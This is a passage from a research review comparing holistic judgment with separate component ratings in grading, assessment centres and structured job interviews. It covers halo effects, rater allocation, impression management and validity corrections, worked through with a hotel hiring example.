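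Changing the weights wouldn't help. Suppose the cause of a hotel's problem is always either staffing or decor, the proposed remedy addresses one or the other, and all four combinations are equally common. A plan works only if the remedy matches the cause. Half the plans for hotels with a staffing problem will then work, and so will half the plans for hotels with a decor problem. Neither the cause nor the remedy alone helps predict whether a plan will work, so any weighted sum of the two has a validity of zero, while a reader who checks whether they match predicts perfectly. A plain sum did well in Dawes's ellipse task because more of each dimension was always better, which isn't true here. Sadler counts 15 possible pairs among six criteria and over 40 larger combinations, any of which might matter for a particular piece of work.

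The manager could reply by adding a criterion for whether the remedy addresses the cause, since a component rating can cover the relation between two parts as easily as it covers a single part. She can do this for every mismatch she foresees, so Sadler's argument depends on the mismatches nobody foresees. Those matter more when people know the criteria and work towards them, as students do, or when developers use the criteria to train an AI system.

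Sadler's evidence that such cases are common comes from conversations with academics. Many recognised the experience, some only after he had described it in detail. He also reports that when a rubric's total differs from a teacher's overall impression, the teacher commonly changes the component scores until the total fits, so those scores can't serve as a check on the impression. No later outcome shows which grade was right, so he has to rely on argument. He holds that a holistic judgment, properly done, can take in more of what matters and therefore gives the truer picture. He concedes that traditional holistic markers suffer from fatigue, halo effects and comparisons with the script they have just read.

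The low values of *C* in lens model research suggest that experts gain little from combinations of cues. But when experts see only the coded cues, these studies can't show what the experts would have gained from a quality that wasn't coded.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) tested whether holistic marks reflect the qualities that teachers say they value. Markers in a science department at a British university gave 3,436 exam essays an overall mark and rated them on seven criteria. The three lecturers who designed the rubric expected critical thinking to account for 50% of the mark in the second year and 60% in the third. In a statistical model of the overall marks, the two critical thinking criteria together had only 32% of the total importance in the second year and 31% in the third, while the two criteria for knowledge and understanding had just over half. Some criteria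 correlated above .7 with each other, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The other markers also may not have shared the three lecturers' expectations. The marks may still have been fair, but a marker who considers the whole essay doesn't necessarily give each quality the importance that the department intends.

According to the same paper, claims that holistic marking is valid are unsubstantiated. It also found that earlier studies of reliability contradict one another. Some reported better agreement between holistic markers, and others between markers who scored each criterion.

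### Better judges and longer horizons

Some defenders of expert judgment object more simply that researchers tested the wrong experts. "Your research only proves that you used poor judges," a university vice-president told Dawes. Dawes calls this arguing from a vacuum. He thinks anyone who believes in better judges should produce them, and the individual results gave him little reason to expect any. None of the students who predicted grades did better than equal weights. Only 9 of Libby's 43 loan officers did better than the ratio of assets to liabilities, and 3 did equally well.

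This reply still holds for the kinds of prediction that Dawes reviewed. A few judges in a large group will beat a plain sum by luck, and an employer would have to know in advance which ones could do it again. The reply has less force against Klein, who can point to real nurses and fire commanders, though he can't show that they outperform a formula. Dawes also wrote that his critics had failed to find a counterexample in 25 years. Grove and colleagues later found a few, but too few to justify trusting experts in general.

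Another objection is that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes, and experts may be better at predicting what matters in the long run. Dawes answers that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, because more unforeseen events intervene. Experts are already less accurate than the formula in the short term, so they would do better in the long term only if the formula's accuracy fell much faster than theirs, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that.

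Later evidence supports the first part of his answer. Kahneman and Klein describe Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The second part is less certain. In Kuncel and colleagues' data, under the stricter correction, experts predicted advancement at work as well as the formula did, but did not match it on job performance. Promotions take years, so this may mean that experts do relatively better over longer periods, but the advancement result rests on only five samples.

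A dean made a different complaint, that a correlation of .4 is hardly better than one of .2 because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variance in later ratings and the committee 4%, and that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest. This reply also holds, because a formula's weak predictions are not evidence that any expert could predict better.

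Dawes and colleagues also answer the objection that formulas are too rigid for a changing world. They point out that users can update a formula as results come in, whereas few clinicians keep careful records of how their predictions turned out. This is a good answer for gradual change, but after a sudden change, such as a new law that alters a whole trade, it may take a long time to collect enough results for an update. An expert who understands what has changed could do better in the meantime.

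### Noticing a mismatch and falling for charm

Someone who sees the whole case can sometimes tell that a persuasive impression is misleading. Suppose Berg says in her answer about coaching that she trained six receptionists last spring, and in her answer about planning that her hotel was closed until the summer. Two raters who each see only one answer may both give her a 4, but a manager who hears both answers will want to know which is true. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and Sadler notes that highly polished work can still fail as a whole.

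But charm can also influence a judgment of the whole the most, because nobody has to say which aspect it bears on. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn their trade but were still too impressed by how a player looked. They add that people's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, not on how good it is. A fluent applicant with a consistent story can therefore win a confident verdict even if only her own word supports it. Because the interviewer will sound sure, her colleagues are likely to believe her more than they should.

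In the equation for testing resistance to persuasion, holistic judgment could thus increase both *b*, the response to real quality, and *c*, the response to presentation. The successes of nurses and fire commanders are little evidence about *c*, because nurses assessing infants and commanders assessing fires don't face anyone trying to impress them. Poker players do face bluffing, and Kahneman and Klein count poker among the games in which people can develop skill. But poker players often see their opponents' cards soon afterward, while interviewers seldom learn which of the applicants they rejected were capable but shy.

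Klein devised the premortem, which uses people's view of the whole to look for faults. The members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. Kahneman liked the method because it counters overconfidence and makes it easier to voice doubts. Once the component ratings are complete, the hotel could do the same with its favourite applicant by asking each interviewer what in her answers doesn't fit. If someone mentions the closed hotel, the manager can telephone and check.

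## Whether separate ratings stay independent

People who recommend component ratings assume that the ratings contain more information than a single overall impression. If five ratings all reflect the same impression, combining them in a formula adds little. MAP delays the overall verdict so that it doesn't influence the component scores. Sceptics doubt that people can keep the scores independent. The teachers Sadler describes often changed their rubric scores until the total matched what they already thought of the work.

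### Five ratings by one manager

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on this. Suppose that whenever the hotel manager rates an applicant on one aspect,

rating = true value + shared impression + random error.

The shared impression is her general feeling about the applicant, and it is part of every score she gives that person. Suppose the impression has a variance of .25 across applicants, the random error has a variance of 1, and all three parts are independent. One rating then has an error variance of 1.25, and the impression accounts for 20% of it. If she averages five ratings, the variance of the random part falls to .20 but that of the impression stays at .25, so the impression accounts for 56% of the total error variance of .45.

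Averaging has removed almost two-thirds of the manager's error variance, so she will predict better. But it has not reduced the effect of presentation on her ratings, which is *c* in the equation for testing resistance.

Averaging can even increase the influence of charm. Suppose Berg and Dahl would be equally good supervisors, but Berg makes an impression one standard deviation above average and Dahl one standard deviation below, which gives Berg a one-point lead on every scale. If the manager rates each of them once, random error often hides this lead, and Berg comes out ahead 76% of the time. If she averages five ratings, that rises to 94%. Averaging is still worth doing because it also shows real differences in ability more reliably.

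In the model, the manager's impression affects her score for planning rotas as strongly as it would affect an overall verdict. Separate ratings would do better than they do under this assumption if a narrow question made her look at the evidence on rotas and forget Berg's smile. We can't work out from the arithmetic whether that happens.

### Five managers with one aspect each

The hotel could instead give each aspect to a different manager. If impressions are personal, one manager warms to Berg while another finds her glib, and these impressions average out along with the random error. The error variance of the mean then falls to 1.25/5, or .25. A single manager could approach that figure only by rating an endless list of aspects. But if Berg's presentation affects every manager the same way, the impression doesn't average out, and the error variance stays at .45.

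| Who rates | Impression | Random error | Total error variance | Share from impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager, one rating | .25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 20% |
| One manager, five aspects | .25 | .20 | .45 | 56% |
| Five managers, personal impressions | .05 | .20 | .25 | 20% |
| Five managers, common impression | .25 | .20 | .45 | 56% |

Most panels probably fall between the last two rows. If half of the impression variance is common to all five managers and half is specific to each manager, the total is .35.

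Splitting the work among raters reduces the effect of a common impression only if they don't see the material that creates it. Five managers who watch the same recorded interview all see Berg's smile. If one manager instead reads only a rota she drafted, and another checks only her till-balancing exercise, the smile can't affect their scores.

The managers can't tell from how closely they agree which row they are in. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 and, for simplicity, that each applicant is equally good at everything. Two managers each rate all five aspects and take the mean. Their means correlate .69 if their impressions are personal and .86 if they share the same impression. In both cases, each manager's mean correlates .83 with true quality.

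### What the direct comparisons measured

The best-known comparison of separate and overall ratings began with a dispute about research grants. *The Nonuse of Psychological Research at Two Federal Agencies* recounts that in 1994 a government report criticised how the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed proposals. One suggestion was that NIH reviewers score each criterion separately. A record from the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services describes reviewers who liked the idea and wanted a test of whether it would improve reliability and how much extra time it would take. NIH refused to switch, arguing that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material.

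In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) had people at scientific conventions rate the presentations. Some gave each presentation a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four and across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters instead of talks, separate ratings again produced more agreement, but the difference was not significant.

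This is evidence about reliability only. Arkes and colleagues could not test accuracy because they had no independent measure of which talks were good, and they did not vary how well the speakers performed. Averaging alone could have produced the result. In the model above, two raters who share the same impression correlate .56 if each gives one rating and .86 if each gives the mean of five, though a polished delivery sways them equally in both cases. A stricter test would have compared the average of the five criterion ratings with the average of five overall ratings of the same talk.

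The separate ratings also had a smaller variance in 35 of the 43 sessions where Arkes and colleagues compared the two methods. Averaging would also reduce the variance. Raters might also have given mostly middling scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave every talk a 3 would not have agreed better about which talks were best.

Individual component ratings can be less reliable than an overall score. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, a collection of research summaries from an American association of colleges and universities, describes a test of a rubric for student speeches. Expert and non-expert raters agreed poorly on word choice (reliability of .23) and persuasiveness (.41), but their overall scores had a reliability of .63. They agreed more on things they could see or hear directly, such as visual aids (.65). An employer who adds vague criteria to a form may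 therefore be adding noise, and a rater with nothing definite to score will probably rely on a general impression.

One older experiment did measure accuracy. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), people rated videotaped lectures using scales that broke performance down at three levels of detail. Breaking it down increased both agreement and accuracy. Asking raters to estimate how often the lecturer did various things, instead of using ordinary scales, improved neither. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for separate ratings than agreement alone. However, researchers who use such tapes usually define accuracy as closeness to scores agreed on by a panel of experts, so a rater charmed by a lively lecturer would count as accurate if the experts had been equally charmed.

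Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, came closer to the question of illegitimate influences. Participants evaluated colleges in two of the three experiments and job applicants in the third. They judged each case as a whole, rated its four characteristics one by one, and chose between cases in pairs. The researchers then added up the separate ratings, weighting them equally or by weights the participants had supplied.

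In the two experiments on colleges, the four characteristics accounted for more of the variance in these sums than in the overall ratings, partly because a sum of four ratings can depend on little besides the four characteristics rated. The sums also matched participants' choices between pairs better than the overall ratings did, although in the second experiment this was true for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60. The comparison with choices tests only whether people are consistent with their own preferences, so it can't show whether they are right about the colleges.

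The third experiment tested what the researchers called gamesmanship, the idea that people prefer overall ratings because these make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. For example, a manager might favour applicants from her old school without having to write down a score for it. The results suggested that participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they rated them separately, which supports the claim that decomposition limits some improper influences. But because participants rated each characteristic by itself, they could tell when they were scoring an irrelevant one. An interviewer encounters Berg's charm and her answers together, with no separate rating for charm that could be left out.

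Participants in all three experiments preferred the overall ratings. If gamesmanship is part of the reason, some people will resist component ratings because of the feature that makes them useful.

### Which score comes first

Testing Kahneman's advice to leave the overall verdict until last requires changing only the order of scoring. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, came close to doing this with 257 papers by American pupils aged about 11 to 14.

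Trained teachers scored each paper on a six-point scale for overall quality and for six traits: ideas, organisation, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions such as spelling. Some gave the overall score first, and others gave it last. Three months later, a different group of teachers gave the same papers either an overall score alone or trait scores alone.

| Average score | Traits first | Overall first | One kind of score only |
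|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The overall score was about a fifth of a point higher when teachers had scored the traits first. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that teachers should give the overall score first, because it then matches the score given by teachers who judge only the whole. MAP's inventors would have teachers score the traits first, since they want the component ratings to change the overall verdict. The pupils' papers had no later outcome that could be used to check which score was better.

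The order of scoring may not have caused the difference. Teachers who scored the traits first gave ideas an average of 3.22, while teachers who scored only the traits gave an average of 2.88, although neither group had given an overall score when they rated ideas. Only six teachers worked in the traits-first order, so they may have been generous scorers. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that going through a paper trait by trait gives a teacher repeated chances to find something to reward, but the teachers who scored only the traits had just as many chances and gave lower scores.

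The shift did not show up in the teachers' agreement rate, which was 95% in both orders. The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were identical or one point apart.

The teachers' comments while scoring suggest that the first judgment influences the later ones, whether it is a trait score or the overall score, though only eight teachers took part in these sessions. One who began with the traits filled two pages of transcript with her reasoning about them, then needed a single sentence for the overall score. Another compared the overall score to "icing on the cake". A teacher who began with the overall score said she had to remind herself that her later scores didn't have to match it. These comments make it more likely that the closed-eyes rating in Kahneman's army interview partly summarised the six scores before it.

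The averages in the table can't show whether an early overall verdict creates a halo. Such a verdict could raise every trait score for papers the teacher likes and lower every trait score for papers she dislikes. This could leave each trait's average unchanged while moving the six scores for any one paper closer together. To detect a halo, researchers would have to compare the correlations among traits in the two orders. They might also vary the order of the traits, which Singer and LeMahieu recommend studying. For example, a manager who scores Berg's conversation with guests first may carry a good impression from it into the score for handling cash.

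### Halo or real ability

Much of the evidence on halo comes from assessment centres, where candidates perform several work exercises, such as a role play or a presentation, and trained assessors rate them on dimensions such as leadership and planning. *Factors which improve the construct validity of assessment centers* (Lievens, 1998) reviewed 21 studies that tried to improve these ratings. It started from the consistent finding that scores for different dimensions in one exercise correlate highly, while scores for the same dimension in different exercises correlate weakly. For example, a candidate's planning score in a role play is closer to her judgment score in that role play than to her planning score in a presentation. *Does the assessment center scoring method affect the cross-situational consistency of ratings?* (Harris, Becker and Smith, 1993) had assessors score by dimension instead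 of by exercise and found much the same pattern. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson et al., 2022) still describes dimensions as contributing little to the ratings. Separate scales alone therefore rarely produce clearly separate scores, even from trained assessors.

Lievens found that some changes help. Assessors distinguish better between dimensions that differ clearly in meaning than between near-synonyms such as tenacity and decisiveness. Teaching assessors a common standard for good and poor performance makes their ratings more accurate, but warning them about halo does not. This makes sense if assessors fall back on a general impression when they don't know what performance earns a 4 for planning.

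However, correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. A candidate who understands the problem in a role play will probably judge it better and plan a better response. Her scores should then rise together, and a rater who deliberately made them differ would make them less accurate.

The same correlation between ratings can come from a real relationship between the aspects or from the manager's overall impression. Suppose the true values of two aspects each have a variance of 1 and correlate .50. If the impression has a variance of .25 and random error a variance of 1, as in the earlier model, one manager's ratings of the two aspects will correlate (.50 + .25)/2.25, or .33. Now suppose the aspects are unrelated, the impression has a variance of .75, and random error has a variance of .50. The ratings again correlate .75/2.25, or .33, and have the same total variance, so nobody could distinguish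 the two cases using only the manager's scores.

If managers' impressions are independent of each other, having a different manager rate each aspect shows whether the aspects really overlap. The correlation falls to .22 if they do and to zero if they don't. But if both managers form the same impression, the correlation stays at .33 in both cases. To distinguish real ability from a shared impression, researchers have to change the presentation while keeping ability fixed, or compare the scores with evidence that the presentation can't have affected.

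Lievens, in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, varied how much candidates' performance differed across dimensions and how consistent it was across exercises. Twenty-six psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students rated the candidates. Their scores reflected the intended dimensions for only one type of candidate, and only when psychologists did the rating. Scores thus seem to stay separate only when the candidate has distinct strengths and the rater can see them. A hotel manager with no training in assessment may be unable to see them.

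### One rater against several

Kolk, Born and van der Flier (2002) tested whether scores on different dimensions are more distinct when different assessors give them. *Impact of Interrater Reliability on the Construct Validity of Assessment Centers* (Drollinger, 2007) describes their two experiments. In the first, some assessors rated a candidate on every dimension in an exercise, while others rated only one. Correlations between dimensions in the same exercise were lower when each score came from a different assessor.

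Assessors with a single dimension to watch also had an easier task, which could have made their ratings more distinct. So in the second experiment, every assessor rated every dimension, and the researchers then selected scores so that no two for a candidate came from the same person. The correlations were again lower, probably because using different raters removed the effect of personal impressions. But in both experiments, different dimensions in one exercise still correlated more highly than the same dimension across exercises. The assessors had watched the same performance, so the remaining correlation could have come from a shared impression or from how well the candidate actually did in that exercise.

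Drollinger questions whether even the drop in correlations under the alternative method shows that the ratings became more independent. The traditional method used the mean of several assessors' scores, while the alternative used single scores, and random error lowers correlations between single scores more than between means. If the true values of two aspects correlate .50, and the random error in each rating has the same variance as the true values, means of three ratings will correlate .38 and single ratings .25, even if assessors' overall impressions have no effect on the ratings.

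She repeated the comparison with 217 law enforcement officers seeking promotion. Three assessors watched or read each exercise and scored the officers on perception, judgment, and organising and planning. Scores for different dimensions in the same exercise correlated between .63 and .89 when she averaged all three assessors' scores, and between .58 and .83 when she took each dimension's score from a different assessor. The difference was not significant. Under either method, scores for the same dimension in different exercises never correlated above .40.

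Her result doesn't settle whether separate raters help, because she mixed scores from assessors who had each scored every dimension. A general impression could already have affected any score she picked. The assessors had also learned in training to compare their scores and resolve differences of more than one point, which would have made their impressions more alike. An employer who wants independent scores would have to assign one dimension to each assessor in advance and keep the assessors from conferring.

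Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, compared two ways for an organisation to divide a large pool of applicants among evaluators. Each evaluator can score a few applicants on every attribute, or many applicants on one attribute. The paper calls the first arrangement holistic, but both are decomposed judgment as this report uses the term, because a fixed rule combines the separate scores.

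One experiment tested whether people rate an attribute better after seeing more applicants. The researchers told 200 online workers that 1,000 applicants had scores between 0 and 300, but not how the scores were distributed, and asked them to place particular scores in the right fifth of the pool. Half of the workers saw 5 scores and half saw 20. The average error was 1.14 fifths for those who saw 5 and 0.84 for those who saw 20. In the group that saw 20, the average error fell from 0.95 on the first page of five scores to 0.74 on the last, although workers could go back and correct earlier answers.

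This is evidence about accuracy, because the researchers knew the right answers. It suggests that a manager will learn what a good draft rota looks like after reading twenty, but may not after reading five. However, the workers judged only numbers, so an applicant's charm couldn't influence them, and nobody rated whole applicants. The result supports one advantage of dividing the work by attribute, but doesn't show whether that arrangement gives better scores overall.

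### When splitting helps the charming candidate

Wang and colleagues also studied what happens when some evaluators are biased, using a theorem and simulations instead of human raters. In their model, a biased evaluator marks down applicants from a disadvantaged group. They found that dividing the work by attribute sometimes made the selection worse, although they had expected it to reduce the effect of the bias.

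For example, suppose two of the hotel's managers score applicants on two aspects, and one of them adds two points to every score he gives a charming applicant such as Berg. If the hotel randomly assigns each applicant to one manager for both aspects, there is a 50% chance that the susceptible manager scores Berg and raises her average by two points. If each manager instead scores one aspect for every applicant, her average always rises by one point. Her expected gain is one point either way, but scoring by aspect reduces the largest possible error from two points to one and makes some error certain.

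Suppose Dahl, whose scores neither manager inflates, would lead by 1.5 points without the bias. If the managers split each applicant's ratings between them, he never loses, but if each manager rates whole applicants, he loses half the time. If he would lead by only half a point, splitting the ratings makes him lose every time. Splitting therefore protects an applicant with a large lead but can hurt one with a small lead.

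Wang and colleagues modeled two evaluators judging applicants on two attributes, with each applicant equally good on both and half the applicants disadvantaged. They proved that dividing the work by attribute never makes the selection worse if only one attribute is open to bias. If both are open to bias and a biased evaluator gives every disadvantaged applicant zero, dividing by attribute helps only if there is more than a 25% chance that the best disadvantaged applicant is over twice as good as the best advantaged one. Their simulations gave similarly mixed results. The bias in the model is a penalty for belonging to a group, but a bonus for charm creates the same trade-off.

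The hotel would gain more by hiding the source of the impression from the raters. Wang and colleagues propose this too but did not test it. Their example is American orchestras that used screens at auditions to hide the players from the judges. Progress in hiring women was limited until someone noticed that the judges could hear high heels on the wooden stage. Some orchestras then laid a carpet, and by this account the number of women they invited suddenly rose. The story is about bias against women and is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how a cue can get past a barrier that seems adequate. Similarly, a written transcript would hide Berg's face and voice from a rater, but her fluent phrasing could still impress him.

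Some work is hard to divide among evaluators. Wang and colleagues point out that instructors can easily mark different questions in an exam, but a reviewer usually has to read a whole scientific paper to judge any part of it. Evaluators who see whole applicants can also save time by stopping when an early score is too low for the applicant to be selected. In simulations with two attributes, stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly if the attributes were strongly correlated.

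Splitting the answers among five managers also prevents them from noticing when two answers conflict, as Berg's answers about coaching and planning do. Once the managers have handed in their scores, a sixth person could check the whole file for contradictions. If she finds one, she can send the affected answers back to the managers who scored them, without adding a general opinion of Berg.

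## Whether structured interviews resist persuasive candidates

Unlike a biopsy slide, a job candidate such as Berg chooses her answers to influence the person evaluating her. Job interviews are therefore the closest human test of whether separate ratings resist persuasion. Psychologists use the term impression management for anything applicants do to control how an interviewer sees them. Applicants use self-focused tactics, such as describing past successes, to look competent, and other-focused tactics, such as flattering the interviewer or agreeing with her opinions, to be liked. Both kinds can be honest. Many researchers call dishonest impression management faking, although Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues use that word only for personality questionnaires. They argue that people distort questionnaires and manage impressions in interviews for the same reason, to get the job.

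### What each part of the structure prevents

A structured interview combines several precautions, and an employer can adopt some without the others. Each addresses a different way charm can affect the decision.

| Element | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis, which settles the aspects before anyone meets the applicants | The manager deciding afterwards that the job needs whatever Berg does best | One of the aspects may itself reward smooth talk |
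| The same questions for everyone | Berg getting easier questions or steering the conversation towards her strengths | Berg can answer the same questions more charmingly |
| Little or no small talk | The manager taking a liking to Berg before the first scored answer | The first answer can have the same effect |
| Anchored scales, which describe what earns each score | The manager scoring her general feeling about an answer | A rehearsed or invented answer can fit the description |
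| A score for each answer before the next question | Later answers changing earlier scores | Earlier answers can influence later scores |
| Several interviewers who score independently | One person's liking deciding the result | All of them may like the same applicant |

Anchored scales do the most to make a score depend on content. To earn a 4 for planning rotas, an applicant might have to describe a rota she drew up and explain how she covered an absence. General remarks about being organised would earn a 2. If Berg talks fluently about her love of order but gives no example, the manager has to give her a 2, however enjoyable the answer was. But Berg can still get a 4 by making up a convincing example.

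Interviewers can also form an impression before the applicant walks in. When 247 mock interviewers judged the same applicant, those who had seen a poorer ranking of the applicant's qualifications rated the interview lower. They also found the applicant less likeable and more conceited, and suspected more deception. An employer can reduce this effect by withholding test scores and earlier rankings until interviewers have submitted their own scores.

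### Interviews with meaningless answers

Evidence from interviews without fixed questions strengthens the case for using them. Dana and colleagues had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most then predicted a second student's grades from the same kind of background information, without an interview.

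Some interviewers could ask any question they liked, while the others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Half of this second group received truthful answers throughout. For the rest, the interviewee switched to a secret rule after a break halfway through. If the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes. Otherwise it was no. This rule gives roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers whatever words the interviewer uses. Even if 60% of the words begin with a letter from the first half, the chance of a yes is only .6² + .4², or 52%.

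Some interviewees feared that the interviews would become obvious nonsense, but none of the interviews did. Interviewers who received random answers felt they had learned as much about the person as those who received truthful ones. They rated the information as slightly more valuable, though the difference was not significant.

Predictions made after an interview had a validity of .31, compared with .61 for predictions made without one and .65 for the earlier grade average alone. These validities correspond to identifying the better student in a random pair 60%, 71% and 73% of the time. The interviewers could see the grade average, so they would have done much better by simply repeating it. Validity did not differ significantly between interviews with random answers (.42), interviews with truthful answers (.20) and interviews in which the interviewer could ask anything (.29).

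The evidence that interviews harm predictions is weaker than the evidence that they inspire confidence. The first experiment used only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters, so all the predictions concerned seven grade averages. Participants also always made the prediction without an interview last, after practising once. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees. Their predictions had a validity of .28 after watching and .26 without an interview, so the interview neither helped nor hurt. When Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments, predictions were still more accurate without interviews, but that result comes mainly from the first experiment.

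The second experiment did confirm that people have trouble recognising meaningless answers. Participants learned afterwards that half the recordings contained random answers and had to say which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought the answers were genuine.

None of the interviewees were trying to win anyone over, and answers chosen by the alphabet weren't chosen to persuade, so the interviewers persuaded themselves. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking. Their suggested explanation is that interviewers adjust their picture of a person as the answers come in and ask follow-up questions until the answers fit. Fixed questions prevent those follow-ups. An anchored scale would also have made the random answers easier to notice, because a bare yes or no can't match a description that requires an example. However, neither experiment included a structured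 interview, so these are only reasons to expect an improvement.

Dana and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in Texas. In 1979 a change in the law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had initially rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and one further year, these students had done as well in academic and clinical work as those the school had initially accepted, and they were no more likely to have dropped out. The interviews had apparently not helped the faculty choose better students.

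### How much better structured interviews predict

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor, correlates .42 with structured interview ratings and .19 with unstructured ones. Structured interviews predicted performance better than every other hiring method compared, including tests of job knowledge and cognitive ability. Given two random applicants, an employer would choose the better performer 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% of the time after unstructured ones.

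Until then, most psychologists had relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave .51 and .38. The new estimates for most hiring methods were .10 to .20 lower, mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected the way earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction.

Range restriction arises here because employers can rate the work only of the applicants they hire. Suppose the hotel interviews 100 applicants, hires the 20 with the highest scores, and rates their work a year later. Those 20 scores are all close together, and even a good interview can't predict much from such small differences, so the correlation between scores and performance comes out lower than it would have been for all 100.

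Researchers can estimate the missing correlation if they know how much the range has narrowed. Let *r* be the correlation among the people hired, and let *U* be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among the people hired. If the employer hired directly on those scores, the correlation among all applicants is about

*r* × *U* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

The correction can be large. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is .60 of that among all applicants, so *U* is 1.67.

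But in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about 80% of studies, researchers interview or test current employees rather than applicants. The employer chose these people by some other method, so the range of the new scores narrows only if the two methods favour the same people. If the methods correlate .50 and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation stays at .90 or more of its original value, so *U* is at most about 1.1.

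The old figures for interviews came from a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and three colleagues. Only 14 of its 245 studies reported how much the range had narrowed. The average *U* in those studies was 1.47, and McDaniel's team applied it to all the others, including those on current employees. This raised the estimate from .37 to .51 for structured interviews and from .27 to .38 for unstructured ones. With a *U* of 1.1, the corrected estimates would have been .40 and .29.

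Sackett and colleagues dropped this correction because the 1994 paper didn't separate studies of applicants from studies of current employees. They then averaged the results with those of a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, which shared only 10 of its 91 studies with the 1994 paper.

| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, uncorrected | .28 | .21 |
| 1994, corrected for unreliable performance ratings | .37 | .27 |
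| 1994, also corrected for range restriction | .51 | .38 |
| 2014, uncorrected | .36 | .13 |
| 2014, with Sackett and colleagues' corrections | .45 | .18 |
| Both combined, with Sackett and colleagues' corrections | .42 | .19 |

The two meta-analyses give different estimates of how much structure helps. With Sackett and colleagues' corrections, structured interviews lead by .10 in the older data and .27 in the newer. The older figure for unstructured interviews also rests on just nine estimates. The combined lead of .23 is therefore less certain than it looks.

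Results also vary widely between employers. In about one setting in ten, structured interviews would have a validity below .18, which is no better than the average unstructured interview. Unstructured interviews would have no validity in about one setting in ten.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They see no compelling evidence that scores are less restricted in studies of current employees than in studies of applicants, and they cite older meta-analyses that found similar correlations in both. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms, adjusted downward. This would work for a published test that thousands of people have taken, but a hotel's own interview questions have no such norms.

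Their argument is stronger when the old and new methods are much alike. Sackett and colleagues accept that the range may narrow a good deal if an employer tries out a new interview on people it originally chose by interview, but they think such studies are uncommon. Since nearly every employer interviews applicants, that assumption seems less safe for interviews than for tests.

The dispute matters less for the comparison between structured and unstructured interviews. When Sackett and colleagues added a correction for indirect range restriction, their validity estimates rose only to .45 for structured interviews and .21 for unstructured ones. When they also assumed that performance ratings are less reliable, the estimates were .48 and .22. Structured interviews remain more than twice as valid under each set of assumptions.

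Neither side's figures show that structured interviews resist persuasion, because removing random error would improve prediction even if persuasive candidates still swayed interviewers. The .42 is even weaker evidence of resistance because it comes largely from interviews with current employees, who gain little by impressing a researcher.

### How far self-presentation affects the ratings

Evidence on persuasion must come from studies that measured how applicants presented themselves. A 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that impression management correlated .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with ratings of job performance.

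Self-presentation correlates .47 with interview ratings and .15 with performance, but this threefold difference overstates how much interviewers overweight it. Even if an interviewer weighted every cue perfectly, each cue would correlate more strongly with her rating than with performance, because performance also depends on many things she can't see. For a perfectly weighted rating, a cue's correlation with the rating equals its correlation with performance divided by the rating's validity. With a validity of .42, self-presentation should therefore correlate .15/.42, or .36, with the interview rating. The observed .47 is too high by .11, rather than by the .32 that a comparison with .15 suggests.

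This calculation assumes that the performance ratings are sound, but a candidate who charms an interviewer may later charm the supervisor who rates her. In 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015, other-focused tactics such as flattery correlated .17 with interview ratings and .25 with ratings of job performance. If half of the .15 correlation in Barrick's data came from supervisors who had been charmed in the same way, the justified correlation between self-presentation and interview ratings would be only .18.

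The same problem affects the validity of interviews in general. If charm raises both the interview score and the supervisor's later rating, it makes the interview look more accurate than it is. If charm correlates .47 with interview scores and .15 with supervisors' ratings, it would produce a correlation of about .07 between the two even if the interviewer learned nothing else about the applicant. That is small compared with the validity of structured interviews (.42), but more than a third of the validity of unstructured ones (.19).

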